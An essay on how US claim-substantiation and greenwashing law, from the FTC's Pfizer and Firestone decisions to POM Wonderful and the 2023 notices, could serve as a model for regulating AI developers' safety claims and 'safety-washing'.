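# Claim Substantiation and Greenwashing Law as Models for Regulating AI Safety Claims

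## Safety claims, green claims and the demand for evidence

Claim substantiation means the evidence a company holds for a factual statement about its product and, in US advertising law, the duty to hold that evidence before making the statement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices advertising, has demanded such evidence from major advertisers since 1971. Regulators in several jurisdictions have since developed detailed versions of the duty for environmental marketing, where words such as "green" or "biodegradable" help sell goods but few buyers can check whether they are true. Developers of AI models now make similar statements about safety. How far the same law could govern them depends a good deal on what a company asserts when it calls a model safe.

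### What "safe" can mean

Readers can take a developer's claim that "our model is safe" in at least five ways. It may describe an outcome (the model does not harm its users or anyone else) or a process (the developer tested the model before release). It may describe a level of risk, as in "low-risk", which concedes that harm can happen but puts the risk below some threshold. It may be a comparison with rival models or with the developer's previous one. It may also be a promise that the developer will keep monitoring the model and will restrict it if it proves dangerous.

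A claim can be true in one of these senses but false in another. A developer can test a model carefully and still release one that does harm, or run no tests and release a harmless one by luck. The safest model on the market may still be dangerous if all the others are too. A developer may sincerely promise at release to monitor a model, then break that promise six months later. Calling a model safe may therefore require five different bodies of evidence, and the developer may have had only one of them in mind.

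### The deception test

US law judges such a word by its likely effect on readers. Section 5 of the FTC Act makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful, and the FTC (1983), in a letter to Congress, drew a three-part test of deception from its decided cases. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead, if the consumer it would mislead is acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if it is material, which means likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The test does not require proof that anyone was deceived or that the company meant to mislead. Two commissioners dissented from the letter, but the FTC (2016) restated the test in nearly the same words in a later policy statement.

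The reasonable consumer standard protects companies from liability for unreasonable readings of their claims. In the FTC's stock example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker who uses the name does not deceive them in the legal sense. A claim is deceptive, however, if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, the seller is liable for the false one. This rule is demanding when a word has five meanings, as "safe" does. A developer that called its model safe, meaning only that it had tested the model, could be liable for implying that the model will not hurt the user.

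How a claim is judged also depends on its audience. The FTC judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so the same claim about an AI model might be acceptable in a technical paper for engineers but not on a website for parents. Dickinson (2025) explains in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* that European law uses a comparable standard, the "average consumer", whom it assumes to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect.

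An express claim states its point outright, while an implied claim is what reasonable readers also take the advertisement to mean. Listerine's label had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly above a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC found that buyers would infer from this placement that the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds, although no sentence said so. The agency considers the impression the whole advertisement makes. It has also warned that accurate text may not correct a false headline, since many people glance only at the headline. This warning is relevant to AI developers, who often publish a short announcement beside a long system card, the document that reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards. A caveat deep in the system card would not necessarily correct an unqualified "safe" in the announcement.

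Materiality is seldom a hard question for safety claims. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, though a company may offer evidence to the contrary. In its 1972 *Firestone* decision, the agency said that it required "scrupulous accuracy" in advertising about safety.

The test leaves out praise that lawyers call puffery. Ordinary buyers do not take obvious exaggeration seriously or expect documents to support it, so it is unlikely to mislead them. The test also leaves out matters of taste and honest opinions whose source and limits the reader understands. An objective claim is different because evidence could support or refute it. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on context. The FTC refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery for a television antenna because the phrase reinforced other, grossly exaggerated claims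 about the product.

"We care deeply about safety" probably counts as praise, while "blocks 99% of attempts to extract private data" plainly does not. The word "safe" on its own is somewhere in between. Changing it to "we believe our model is safe" may not help a developer much, since the FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a representation of fact, and few parties are more expert on a model than the company that built it. The FTC can also act on promises, because it counts failure to perform promised services as a deceptive practice.

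### False, or merely unsupported

Enforcers can challenge an objective claim under a falsity rule, which requires them to prove that the claim is untrue, or under a substantiation rule, which requires them to prove only that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim.

A company can break the second rule even if its claim is true, because an objective claim implies that the company has grounds for it. The FTC (1984), in its policy statement on substantiation, reasoned that consumers would rely less on a claim if they knew the advertiser had no reasonable basis for believing it. A company without such a basis has therefore misled them about its grounds. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law-review note on the FTC decision that founded the doctrine, quotes the agency's warning that an unsupported claim breaks the law "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true". If an advertisement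 mentions a kind of proof, as "tests prove" does, the company must have at least that proof. Otherwise, the FTC decides how much evidence is enough by weighing six factors, including the consequences of a false claim and the cost of obtaining the evidence.

In an invented example, a developer advertises that its chatbot "blocks 99% of attempts to extract private data". The table uses this claim and four sets of facts to show how the two rules differ.

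| Facts | Falsity rule | Substantiation rule |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran no tests; a university later measures 99% | No violation | Violation from the day of publication |
| The developer ran no tests; nobody ever measures the rate | The enforcer cannot prove its case | Violation from the day of publication |
| The developer ran no tests; a university later measures 60% | Violation | Violation from the day of publication |
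| Sound tests before launch showed 99%; later, better tests show 60% | Violation | No violation at launch; the developer can hardly repeat the claim once it knows |

The second row matters most for AI. Where measurement is expensive or the methods are immature, a falsity rule leaves most claims alone because nobody can show that they are wrong. Under a substantiation rule, the company that wants to make a claim must pay to find out whether it is true. The first row is less harsh in practice than the formal rule suggests. The FTC says that later proof does not absolve a company, but it has also said that a complaint is often inappropriate once good evidence shows the claim to be true.

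The FTC used both theories against F&G, a company that sold paint as thermal insulation. Advertising Law Updates' *Do You Have a "Reasonable Basis" For Your Advertising Claims?* describes the case, which a federal court in Georgia decided in August 2022. F&G advertised an R-value, the standard measure of resistance to heat flow, above 30; the FTC put the true figure at well under one. The company had never tested the paint and relied on data from the paint's inventor. It also argued that the lack of customer complaints showed the paint worked. The court held that neither the inventor's data nor the lack of complaints was a reasonable basis. An AI developer that cites a year without reported problems since launch as proof of safety would be making much the same argument.

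Under the falsity rule, private plaintiffs in California must prove that a claim is false or misleading. In *Kwan v. Sanmedica Int'l* (2017), a buyer sued over a supplement whose seller called it "clinically tested" to raise human growth hormone by an average of 682%. She alleged that no credible science supported the figure and that the only study identified on the seller's website had never gone through peer review. The trial court had told her that attacking the study's methods was not enough and that she needed facts disproving the claim. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal. California prosecutors, unlike private buyers, may demand a company's evidence before suing, but they too must prove the claim false or misleading.

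*Kwan* is discouraging for private plaintiffs in California who would challenge an AI safety claim, because the developer holds the records that could disprove "we tested it". Some of these suits may still be possible. In December 2017 the Ninth Circuit (2017) called it unsettled whether a plaintiff can attack a claim of clinical proof as false without affirmative evidence against it, and "safety-tested" is closer to "clinically proven" than to a bare "safe".

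### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

The law can leave customers to police the claims made about many products. The FTC is slow to bring deception cases over goods that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat business. This check fails for credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot establish even after use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added this category to search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before purchase, and experience goods, which they can judge by using them. Dulleck and colleagues, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good.

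Many environmental properties are credence qualities, which buyers cannot verify even by using the product. Washing with a shampoo, for example, does not reveal whether its supply chain is low-carbon. AI safety is also a credence quality when the feared harm is rare or falls on someone else. A user who has a thousand harmless conversations with a model learns almost nothing about a failure that occurs once in ten million, or about whether a stranger could use the model to plan an attack. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares complex models with aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate either, and points out that learning from failures after release leaves the public exposed in the meantime. Some safety properties are easier for users to check, such as whether a chatbot insults them.

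Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, distinguish credence attributes from what they call Potemkin attributes, and the distinction fits the meanings of "safe" well. They class safety against rare or diverse threats as a credence attribute, which a single customer cannot see but an organised outsider can by collecting enough observations. How rigorously a developer tested its system is a Potemkin attribute, which no outsider can observe without inside information. Independent researchers can therefore check a claim about outcomes, at some expense, but checking a claim about testing requires access to the developer's records. An enforcer therefore needs the power to demand documents, which the FTC has and an ordinary customer lacks.

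Competition does not reliably fix the problem. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model a competitive market in which customers can never assess the service they need, and find no equilibrium without fraud. Their customers depend on an expert's diagnosis, so the result applies to product claims only by analogy. Voluntary disclosure is not reliable either. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes AI suppliers as free to highlight favourable benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, while under-reporting limitations and safety risks.

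### Greenwashing and safety-washing

When companies exploit this gap in environmental marketing, it is called greenwashing. The OECD policy paper *Protecting and empowering consumers in the green transition* defines greenwashing as "false or misleading environmental claims". *Making environmental claims* (2021), a research review for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, found that greenwashing can improve consumers' impression of a product or firm while it goes undetected, but can damage the firm's reputation once discovered. The review cautioned that many of the underlying studies cover single sectors and do not generalise well.

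Safety-washing, the AI counterpart of greenwashing, means making a product or developer appear safer than the evidence supports. The word spread through *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post published on 1 July on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Scholl expected that as money and attention flowed into AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), more people would misleadingly present their projects as helping it. He proposed a word modelled on greenwashing because people notice a thing more easily once it has a name. His example was a newly launched company that called its plan to train models to operate other software the "safest path to general intelligence", a comparative safety claim with very little support. He admitted that he knew the company's plans only from its website.

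People have since extended the term in two ways. *Beware safety washing*, a 2023 forum post, applied it to companies that mislead people about how high a priority safety is for them. One commenter replied that emissions can at least be measured, while nobody yet knows the right approach to AI safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied the term to research. They extracted a measure of general capability from models' benchmark scores to test whether safety benchmarks measure anything else. If a "safety" score rises only because the model has become more capable, a developer can mislead people by reporting accurate scores.

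A related term, "AI washing", means exaggerating how much AI a product contains or how well it works. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, also applies the term to ethics pledges that have no policy, board or audit behind them, which is where the two terms overlap.

### Checking before or after publication

A substantiation rule requires a company to have evidence before it makes a claim, but does not set a time for anyone to check that evidence. Under the US system, the company publishes on its own judgment, and the FTC may later ask for the evidence, usually through a non-public letter or, if necessary, a formal demand. Most claims are never checked this way. The system costs honest companies and the government little, and it relies on companies' fear of being asked. However, a false claim can circulate for months or years before an investigation ends,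 which is tolerable for insulating paint but less tolerable for a product whose failures could be severe and irreversible.

Under prior verification, a claim may appear only after an independent body has examined the evidence and approved it. Campaigners have pressed for this in environmental marketing. ECOS's *Too Good To Be True* (2021), a report on claims about plastic products, proposed a list of banned claims, a list of permitted claims with a common method for proving each, and a pre-approval mechanism for everything else. Prior verification makes every company pay for the check, including those that would have told the truth anyway.

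Voluntary certification is a middle course in which an outside assessor vouches for a company's claim, but companies without a certificate may still make claims. Cihon and colleagues find that such schemes work better when qualified assessors gather their own evidence, rather than relying only on the applicant's documents, and when they repeat the assessment over time. Repeat assessments are especially necessary for AI because a developer can change a model after release, and a certificate issued at launch would then describe a product that customers no longer use.

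## The reasonable-basis rule in US advertising law, 1971 to 2015

The FTC now asks companies for their evidence privately and one at a time, but it began in public in the summer of 1971, when it started ordering whole industries to submit the evidence behind their advertisements. It used its power to require written reports from corporations. The first orders went to makers of cars, air conditioners, electric shavers and television sets, and later ones to makers of toothpaste, cold remedies and detergents. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, written soon after the orders began, describes the programme's main purpose as educational. The FTC expected consumer groups to read the submissions and turn buyers against companies whose evidence was weak, and it expected companies that anticipated this to check their claims before making them.

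Hardly anyone read the submissions. The first four industries sent volumes of data, and the FTC admitted that two-thirds of the information was questionable or too technical to understand. The makers of cold remedies delayed their submissions for almost a year, by which time the advertising campaign was old. In the programme's first year, nobody outside the agency pointed out a gap that its own staff had missed. An institute at Georgetown University's law school did better in December 1972 with a study of 59 claims about television sets. It found that 32 were inadequately supported and another 14 described features standard on every model. Apparently only four were passable, including claims by Sony, which advertised the result under the headline "SONY. NO BALONEY."

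Technical evidence was of little direct use to buyers, but a competitor with a reason to publicise it could use it, and so could the FTC's lawyers. The agency began asking companies for plain-language summaries and building cases from the evidence they had sent. Late in 1972 it challenged General Motors for advertising the Chevrolet Vega as the best-handling passenger car ever built in the United States, a description the company had taken from *Road & Track*, an independent magazine. The FTC alleged only that General Motors had no reasonable basis for the claim.

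### Pfizer and the sunburn product

The legal rule behind that complaint came from a case about Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment sold by Pfizer. In the television advertisement, a model applied the product and said that it "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". The FTC charged, among other things, that the advertisements misleadingly implied support from scientific studies, according to Quimbee's *In re Pfizer, Inc*.

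The five-member Commission that heads the agency rejected that charge in July 1972. It regarded the advertisements as entertainment that did not suggest laboratory work to anyone, and held that the law did not require well-controlled scientific tests for this claim. It then announced a broader rule, under which a company treats consumers unfairly if it makes a positive factual claim without a reasonable basis. Buyers of a product advertised this way cannot choose rationally and bear the risk that it will not work. Competitors who sell on price or quality may lose customers to a claim that nobody has checked. The Commission thought the manufacturer should bear the risk instead, by checking the claim before making it.

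In 1972, how much checking was enough depended on the type and specificity of the claim, the nature of the product, the possible consequences if the claim was false, the type and accessibility of the evidence, and how far consumers were likely to rely on the claim. For some hazardous products, only scientific or medical tests were enough. For others, a company could rely on a study of the medical literature or even the informed judgment of experts. The Commission would ask whether tests existed, whether they were of reasonable quality and whether the company had reasonably relied on them, but it did not intend to settle disputes between testing experts.

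Pfizer's evidence was unimpressive. The company had tested Un-Burn for safety on animals and people, but before the campaign it had not tested on people whether the product relieved pain. It had injected guinea pigs with benzocaine, one of the ingredients, and collected literature showing that doctors had used benzocaine and menthol on sunburn for at least fifty years. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* objects that injecting guinea pigs could hardly show how a product applied to the skin affects human nerves. The Commission nevertheless dismissed the complaint. It suggested that a company drawing on clinical experience could have a reasonable basis even if the medical literature conflicted. One commissioner dissented because the dismissal prevented any court from testing the new doctrine.

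A weaker form of the duty already existed for safety claims. In 1963 the FTC considered an inflatable swimming aid that supposedly made its wearer "unsinkable". It said it was "inclined to think" that an advertiser must make reasonable inquiries before making any claim that could injure users if false. *Pfizer* extended the idea to products whose failure would cost the buyer only money.

Critics of the extension said that Congress did not seem to have wanted it. In the debates on the 1938 amendment that gave the FTC power over deceptive practices, Senator Wheeler, who co-wrote the amendment, said the agency could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly thought his rayon was the best in the world. Critics also said the test was hard to apply in advance, because a company could weigh every factor conscientiously and the FTC could then weigh the same factors and reach the opposite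 result.

### "The Safe Tire"

In September 1972, two months after *Pfizer*, the FTC decided a case about the word "safe". The tire maker Firestone had run advertisements headed "The Safe Tire" from Christmas Day 1967 until May 1968. Firestone told buyers that they would get a safe tire whatever they paid. It also said that it personally inspected its tires and put every new design through tests "far exceeding any driving condition you'll ever encounter", and that all its tires met or exceeded federal testing requirements.

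The agreed facts in the Sixth Circuit's *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973) were quite favourable to the company. Both sides accepted that Firestone had taken due care and had done its best to use the finest manufacturing, testing and quality-control methods known to the industry, and that even those methods could not ensure that every tire was free of defects. Firestone argued that its advertisement told buyers the same thing, that it had done everything humanly and technically possible.

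The FTC thought that Firestone promised more by calling its tires "safe" without qualification. It held that the company had misled buyers by suggesting that no tire would be defective, when it admitted that some would be. It also found that Firestone had implied the tires were safe under all conditions of use, because the company described tests harsher than any real road and mentioned no limit to the tires' safety. Firestone's careful process was therefore no defence to a claim that readers took to be about outcomes, and describing the tests had made the implied promise stronger.

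Firestone stressed that, in a consumer survey it had commissioned, a large majority of respondents did not read the advertisement as a guarantee of absolute safety. But 15.3% of a scientifically selected sample of tire buyers took it to mean either that every tire was safe however they used it or that every tire would be free of defects. The court said it would be hard to overturn the FTC's finding if the advertisement had misled 15% of the buying public, or even 10%. The court was reviewing the agency deferentially, as the statute requires, so *Firestone* does not establish 15% as a threshold, but it does show that a company can lose over a reading that most of its customers do not share.

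The FTC's order allowed Firestone to advertise safety but prohibited "The Safe Tire" and similar phrases, any suggestion that the tires were free of defects or safe in all conditions, and any misrepresentation of the company's inspections. Any other safety claim had to include a clear, nearby disclosure that safety depends on inflation pressure, vehicle weight, wear and other operating conditions. A student group had also asked for corrective advertising, but the FTC refused to order it. Two commissioners dissented from the decision.

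A second Firestone advertisement raised the question of evidence more directly. The company had claimed in national magazines that its Wide Oval tire would "stop 25% quicker", and it offered one comparative test from May 1966 as support. On wet, smooth concrete at 15 miles per hour, the Wide Oval stopped in an average of 53.2 feet over ten runs, while a Firestone tire of ordinary width took 75.8 feet. The Wide Oval's stopping distance was 29.8% shorter, so on that surface it did better than the company claimed.

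The FTC did not dispute the test's accuracy but objected that Firestone had used one set of runs on one surface to support a claim about all roads, all weather and all ordinary tires. The agency's expert witness seemed to concede that a tire that stopped faster on a wet surface would also do so on a dry one, but he would not agree that any single surface represented driving conditions across the country. His own research had used five surfaces and about 65 sets of tires.

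The court upheld the FTC on this advertisement as well, although it was "by no means sure" the tire did not stop 25% quicker, because the issue was whether Firestone could substantiate the claim. The FTC had reasoned that the claim concerned human safety and that consumers had neither the equipment nor the knowledge to test it. Economists would soon call this a credence claim. The order required Firestone to support any future claim about the safety or performance of its tires with competent scientific tests. The company also had to keep the results, the original data and a detailed description of the method open to inspection for three years after it last used the claim.

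### The 1984 policy statement

After public comment, the FTC (1984) set out the rule in a policy statement. Advertisers must have evidence for both express and implied claims before publishing them. The FTC accepted that companies are unlikely to have evidence for meanings they do not believe they have conveyed, but it expected them to know how reasonable people would read their advertisements and to have evidence for those readings.

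The amount of evidence depends first on what the advertisement itself announces. A company must have any kind of proof that it mentions, and also any kind that it only hints at. If an advertisement announces nothing, the FTC may still look at surveys or expert testimony to find out what consumers would expect. Only when these do not settle the matter does it turn to the six Pfizer factors:

- what kind of claim the company is making
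- what kind of product it is selling
- how much harm would follow if the claim were false
- how much good the claim would do if it were true
- how much the company would have to spend to obtain the evidence
- how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

Since 1972, the list had dropped consumers' reliance as a separate factor, replaced the accessibility of the evidence with cost, and added the benefits of a true claim and the views of experts. These changes brought the test much closer to weighing costs and benefits.

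The FTC allows itself to use evidence that a company gathers after publishing a claim in three ways. First, it may decline to pursue a claim that has proved true. Second, it may use the later evidence to judge what the company had at the time. For instance, if a small early study looked weak, a bigger one might show that the weakness made no practical difference. But a company may not replace inadequate evidence with entirely new support. Third, the FTC may write a narrower order if evidence at trial suggests that the claim is true.

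The statement also ended the industry-wide demands of 1971. The FTC had concluded that they were costly for everyone and had brought "little or no law enforcement benefit" over requests to individual companies. It thought the public would have little to contribute and would rarely hear of an investigation before it was over. Approval from an industry's self-regulatory body would not protect a company either, because the FTC would make its own judgment.

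### When a false claim is dangerous and proof is expensive

For many products, the factors all favor the same standard of proof. Firestone's customers depended on their tires for their lives, for example, and the company owned a laboratory and a test track. Cases are harder when a false claim could do great harm but good evidence is very expensive. The potential harm then favors strict proof, while the cost of evidence favors leniency. The benefits of a true claim also favor leniency, because a company that cannot afford the proof may not make the claim. The FTC has never published weights for the factors.

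Suppose a safety claim has a 10% chance of being false. It would benefit the public by $4 million if true and cause $50 million of harm if false, and a conclusive test would cost $3 million. Without the test, the expected benefit is $3.6 million and the expected harm is $5 million, so the claim does more harm than good on average. Testing first keeps a false claim from being published and leaves an expected net gain of $0.6 million after the cost of the test. If the company would earn too little from the claim to pay for the test, it will not make the claim, which is still a better outcome than making it untested.

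If the harm were instead $20 million, the expected harm would fall to $2 million, less than the price of the test, and the untested claim would produce an expected gain of $1.6 million. Demanding the test would then make the public worse off. High cost is therefore a good reason to accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is modest, but a poor one when the harm is very large. The calculation also depends on the 10% probability, which is usually unknown. The sixth factor, what experts in the field consider reasonable, is therefore particularly important, but it helps only if the experts agree.

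### Thompson Medical and claims of proof

The FTC attached its policy statement to *Thompson Medical* (FTC, 1984), a decision about Aspercreme, a rub for minor arthritis pain that contained no aspirin. Thompson Medical's national advertising had raised annual sales from $589,000 in 1978 to more than $5 million in 1981. The FTC sorted the company's advertisements by the kind of proof they claimed to have.

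Three print advertisements made establishment claims, meaning they stated or implied a particular kind of proof. Two described tests by a leading arthritis specialist on his own patients, and one of these called the work a "controlled clinical test". The third said the pain reliever was "clinically proven". The FTC thought readers of all three would expect evidence acceptable to medical scientists. It did not find that the other advertisements claimed any particular level of proof, and it judged them by the Pfizer factors instead. The FTC rejected Thompson's arguments that the print advertisements had reached few people and that the claims were not prominent in the text.

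A claim that a drug works can require clinical studies even if the advertisement does not say "clinically proven." The administrative law judge who first heard the case ordered Thompson to have "competent and reliable scientific or medical evidence" for any claim that a painkiller of this kind worked, whether or not the advertisement mentioned tests. The evidence had to include at least two double-blind, well-controlled clinical studies, conducted independently by different researchers. Thompson could instead rely on a final standard from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), except for claims that its product was better or safer than another. The full Commission adopted the judge's findings with some exceptions, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Commission's decision in 1986.

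*Thompson Medical* also completed a change in the FTC's legal theory. In *Pfizer*, the FTC had treated claims made without evidence as unfair to consumers. It now treated them as deceptive, because an objective claim implies that the advertiser has evidence for it. The amount of evidence required therefore depends more on what buyers believe they are being told.

The FTC was careful about implied comparisons. Thompson had advertised in one magazine that Aspercreme "Works faster, safer than aspirin", which the FTC treated as an express claim of superiority. Other advertisements said only that the cream did not upset the stomach or had no side effects. The agency's lawyers argued that readers would infer that the cream was better than aspirin. The Commission thought this possible but no more likely than the alternative, and it refused to find that these advertisements implied superiority without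 evidence of how consumers understood them.

"Competent and reliable scientific evidence" has since become the FTC's standard phrase for health and safety claims. Its orders usually define the phrase as tests, studies or other evidence that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The definition does not specify a number or type of test. According to National Law Review, the FTC told companies in a 2023 notice that any objective product claim needs a reasonable basis of competent and reliable evidence, a health or safety claim needs competent and reliable scientific evidence, and a claim to treat or cure a serious disease needs at least one well-controlled human trial. LexBlog's *FTC Puts Nearly 700 Companies on Notice of Potential Penalties* (2023) reports that a company that uses the phrase "scientifically or clinically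 proven" must have enough evidence "to satisfy the relevant scientific community of the claim's truth".

That last standard is difficult to meet in a field whose experts disagree. The problem appeared as early as 1973, when the FTC issued complaints against the leading makers of headache remedies. An FTC official argued that unqualified claims of superiority were unfair because nobody knew quite how painkillers worked and the tests contradicted one another. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* replied that this came close to demanding conclusive proof, since a single credible dissenter could then defeat almost any claim. That objection is a good one when a company says only that its product works, but weaker when the company says science has established the point.

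### POM Wonderful and the limits of strictness

By 2011 the FTC was asking for two clinical trials from food companies as well as drug makers. Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation* (2011) described recent orders that required two double-blind, placebo-controlled human studies for certain health claims. According to the paper, it was an open question whether the general standard had changed. A case against POM Wonderful, a seller of pomegranate juice, partly resolved that question.

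By 2010 POM, its owners and an affiliate had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies at 44 institutions. From 2003 to 2010 POM advertised its products as helping against heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The D.C. Circuit's *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015) compares the main studies with what the company told the public.

| Lead researcher | Design | Result | What POM told the public |
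|---|---|---|---|
| Aviram | 10 patients with narrowed arteries drank juice for a year; 9 did not | Artery-wall thickness fell by up to 30% with juice and rose 9% without | A "30% decrease in arterial plaque" |
| Ornish (arteries) | 73 patients, randomised against a placebo, one year | No significant difference | Nothing |
| Davidson | 289 patients, randomised against a placebo, 18 months | No significant difference overall | Nothing |
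| Ornish (blood flow) | 45 patients, randomised against a placebo; stopped after three of twelve planned months | Better on one of three measures | A 17% improvement in blood flow |
| Pantuck | 46 men already treated for prostate cancer, no control group | A marker of tumour growth took 54 months to double, up from 15 | The increase, without noting that the earlier treatment often has the same effect |
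| Padma-Nathan | 53 men who took juice and a placebo in turn | No effect on a validated questionnaire; a near-significant one on a single unvalidated question | Only the result of the single question |

POM had delayed publication of the Davidson study, the largest of the six, until 2009. In 2008 and 2009 it spent $1 million on a campaign that promoted the Aviram figures and mentioned neither of the later studies that cast doubt on them. POM was at fault for reporting selectively from a large body of research, some of it quite good. The FTC's order therefore required evidence sufficient to support a claim "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable scientific evidence".

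Four of the five commissioners found that 36 advertisements and promotional items were false or misleading. The agency's lawyers had asked for prior verification, which would have required POM to get FDA approval before making any claim to treat or prevent a disease. The Commission declined, but it barred POM from making such claims without two randomised, controlled human trials.

POM argued that the order violated the First Amendment, which protects commercial speech only if it is not misleading. The D.C. Circuit rejected most of POM's challenges. It upheld the finding that many of the advertisements were deceptive and therefore unprotected. It also upheld the order to the extent that it required one randomised trial before POM claimed that its products treat or prevent a disease.

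The court struck out the requirement for a second trial. An order that governs future advertising can suppress true claims along with false ones, so the court applied the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* test, under which the government must show that a restriction on truthful commercial speech serves a substantial interest and is no broader than that interest justifies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit's POM Wonderful Decision Calls Into Question* (2015) quotes the judges' reasoning that a second trial is expensive and that a categorical bar on claims without one might deny people "useful, truthful information" about products that can treat or prevent serious disease. Boranian (2015) compares the FTC's order with the FDA's practice of typically requiring two large trials before it approves a new drug. The court would not let the FTC apply a similar rule to every disease claim.

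Under *POM*, US regulators can therefore demand rigorous evidence, even if it is expensive, but they must be able to justify how much they require. An agency that required several independent evaluations for every claim of a certain type would have to explain why one good evaluation was not enough.

### Did the rule make advertising more credible?

Sauer and Leffler (1990), in *Did the Federal Trade Commission's Advertising Substantiation Program Promote More Credible Advertising*, studied how the market responded to the programme. They could not observe credibility directly, so they examined changes in how heavily companies advertised, which media they chose, the wealth of media companies and the progress of new entrants. They reasoned that advertising becomes more valuable to sellers when buyers trust it, especially to new entrants, who have no reputation to rely on. They concluded that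 the evidence suggested advertising had become more credible.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because Sauer and Leffler measured the behaviour of advertisers and markets and did not count false claims before and after 1971. The programme also combined a new legal definition of deception with more vigorous enforcement, so we cannot tell from a change in the market which of the two was responsible. A law-and-economics survey on FindLaw cites the study as showing that the shift in the burden of proof made advertising more informative, a firmer conclusion than Sauer and Leffler drew.

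Other economists doubted that the FTC was challenging important claims. Earlier research had found that a company's share price fell sharply when the agency accused it of illegal advertising. In *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough*, Higgins and McChesney investigated why the price did not fall when the FTC announced an investigation and a settlement together. Drawing on a single recent case, they argued that many of the challenged messages had not mattered to consumers. If so, removing them would have done little for buyers. The argument is weaker for safety claims, because buyers have more reason to care about them.

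### True claims that companies do not make

The most persistent criticism of strict proof rules is that they suppress true information. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* gives the example of breakfast cereals. Advertisements with health information led competitors to run their own, and the public learned more about what was in its food. The information appears to have been right, so the public gained enormously from advertising that a rule demanding near-certain proof would have prevented. The harm would have been small if the information had been wrong.

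Some of the evidence for this view comes from FTC staff, who studied Americans' consumption of fat, saturated fat and cholesterol between 1977 and 1990. They found that claims in advertisements and on labels may have been important in helping people choose better diets in the late 1980s. The effect of these claims is uncertain because people were also hearing about diet from many other sources in those years.

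Companies can also respond to a proof requirement by making their advertising vaguer. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* warned in 1973 that advertisers might replace factual claims, which need evidence, with mood and entertainment. A strict rule for claims such as "our tires stop 25% quicker" could then lead to more advertisements about the joy of driving, and buyers would learn less.

Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the FTC in the *POM* case, defended the agency's preference for randomised trials. It argued that the FTC leaves companies room to rely on developing science while protecting consumers from false claims about disease, and noted that POM had evidence contradicting its advertisements. Companies can also often describe preliminary results as preliminary. POM, for example, could have reported that a study of 19 people found a benefit and that two larger studies did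 not.

The critics have the better case when a false claim would do little damage, as with cereal, but they are less convincing when it could injure people who rely on it. A buyer who wrongly believes a product is safe may give up precautions that would have protected her. The 1984 factors allow for this difference, and the *POM* court objected to requiring a fixed number of trials largely because doing so left no room for such judgment.

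### Money after AMG Capital

The FTC's power to punish unsupported claims was weak at the start and has recently become weaker. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* observed that an order to stop a claim was no real sanction for a first offence and that proceedings usually outlasted the advertising campaign. The FTC could seek penalties only against companies that disobeyed a final order. The makers of the tonic Geritol had to pay more than $800,000, then the largest such judgment, but only after fifteen years of investigations, orders and evasions. In the early 1970s the FTC also began to propose corrective advertising, which would typically require a company to devote a quarter of a product's advertising to a retraction for a year or two.

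The agency later found a stronger remedy in Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go directly to federal court. For years it used that section to obtain refunds for customers and make companies give up their profits. In *AMG Capital* (April 2021), the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) allows the FTC to stop unlawful conduct but not to recover money in this way, as Crowell & Moring's *Health Product Advertisers Beware* explains. The agency also cannot impose civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2023) cites both this gap and *AMG* as the reason for the FTC's next step.

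The FTC took that step in March 2023 by approving a notice about unsupported product claims. It sent the notice to about 670 companies that market non-prescription drugs, homeopathic products, dietary supplements or functional foods (FTC, 2023). The FTC based the notice on 13 decided cases, including *Thompson Medical* and *POM Wonderful*. A company that engages in conduct it knows the agency has already found unlawful can face a penalty of up to $50,120 per violation, and the FTC sends the notice to help prove that knowledge. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower procedure under Section 19 of the Act, but only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is difficult to prove against a company that sincerely believed a claim it had never tested.

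## The US Green Guides since 1992

Under the reasonable-basis rule, a company must work out for itself how readers will interpret its claims and how much evidence each interpretation needs. For environmental claims, the FTC has published its own answers since 1992 in the Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims, commonly known as the Green Guides.

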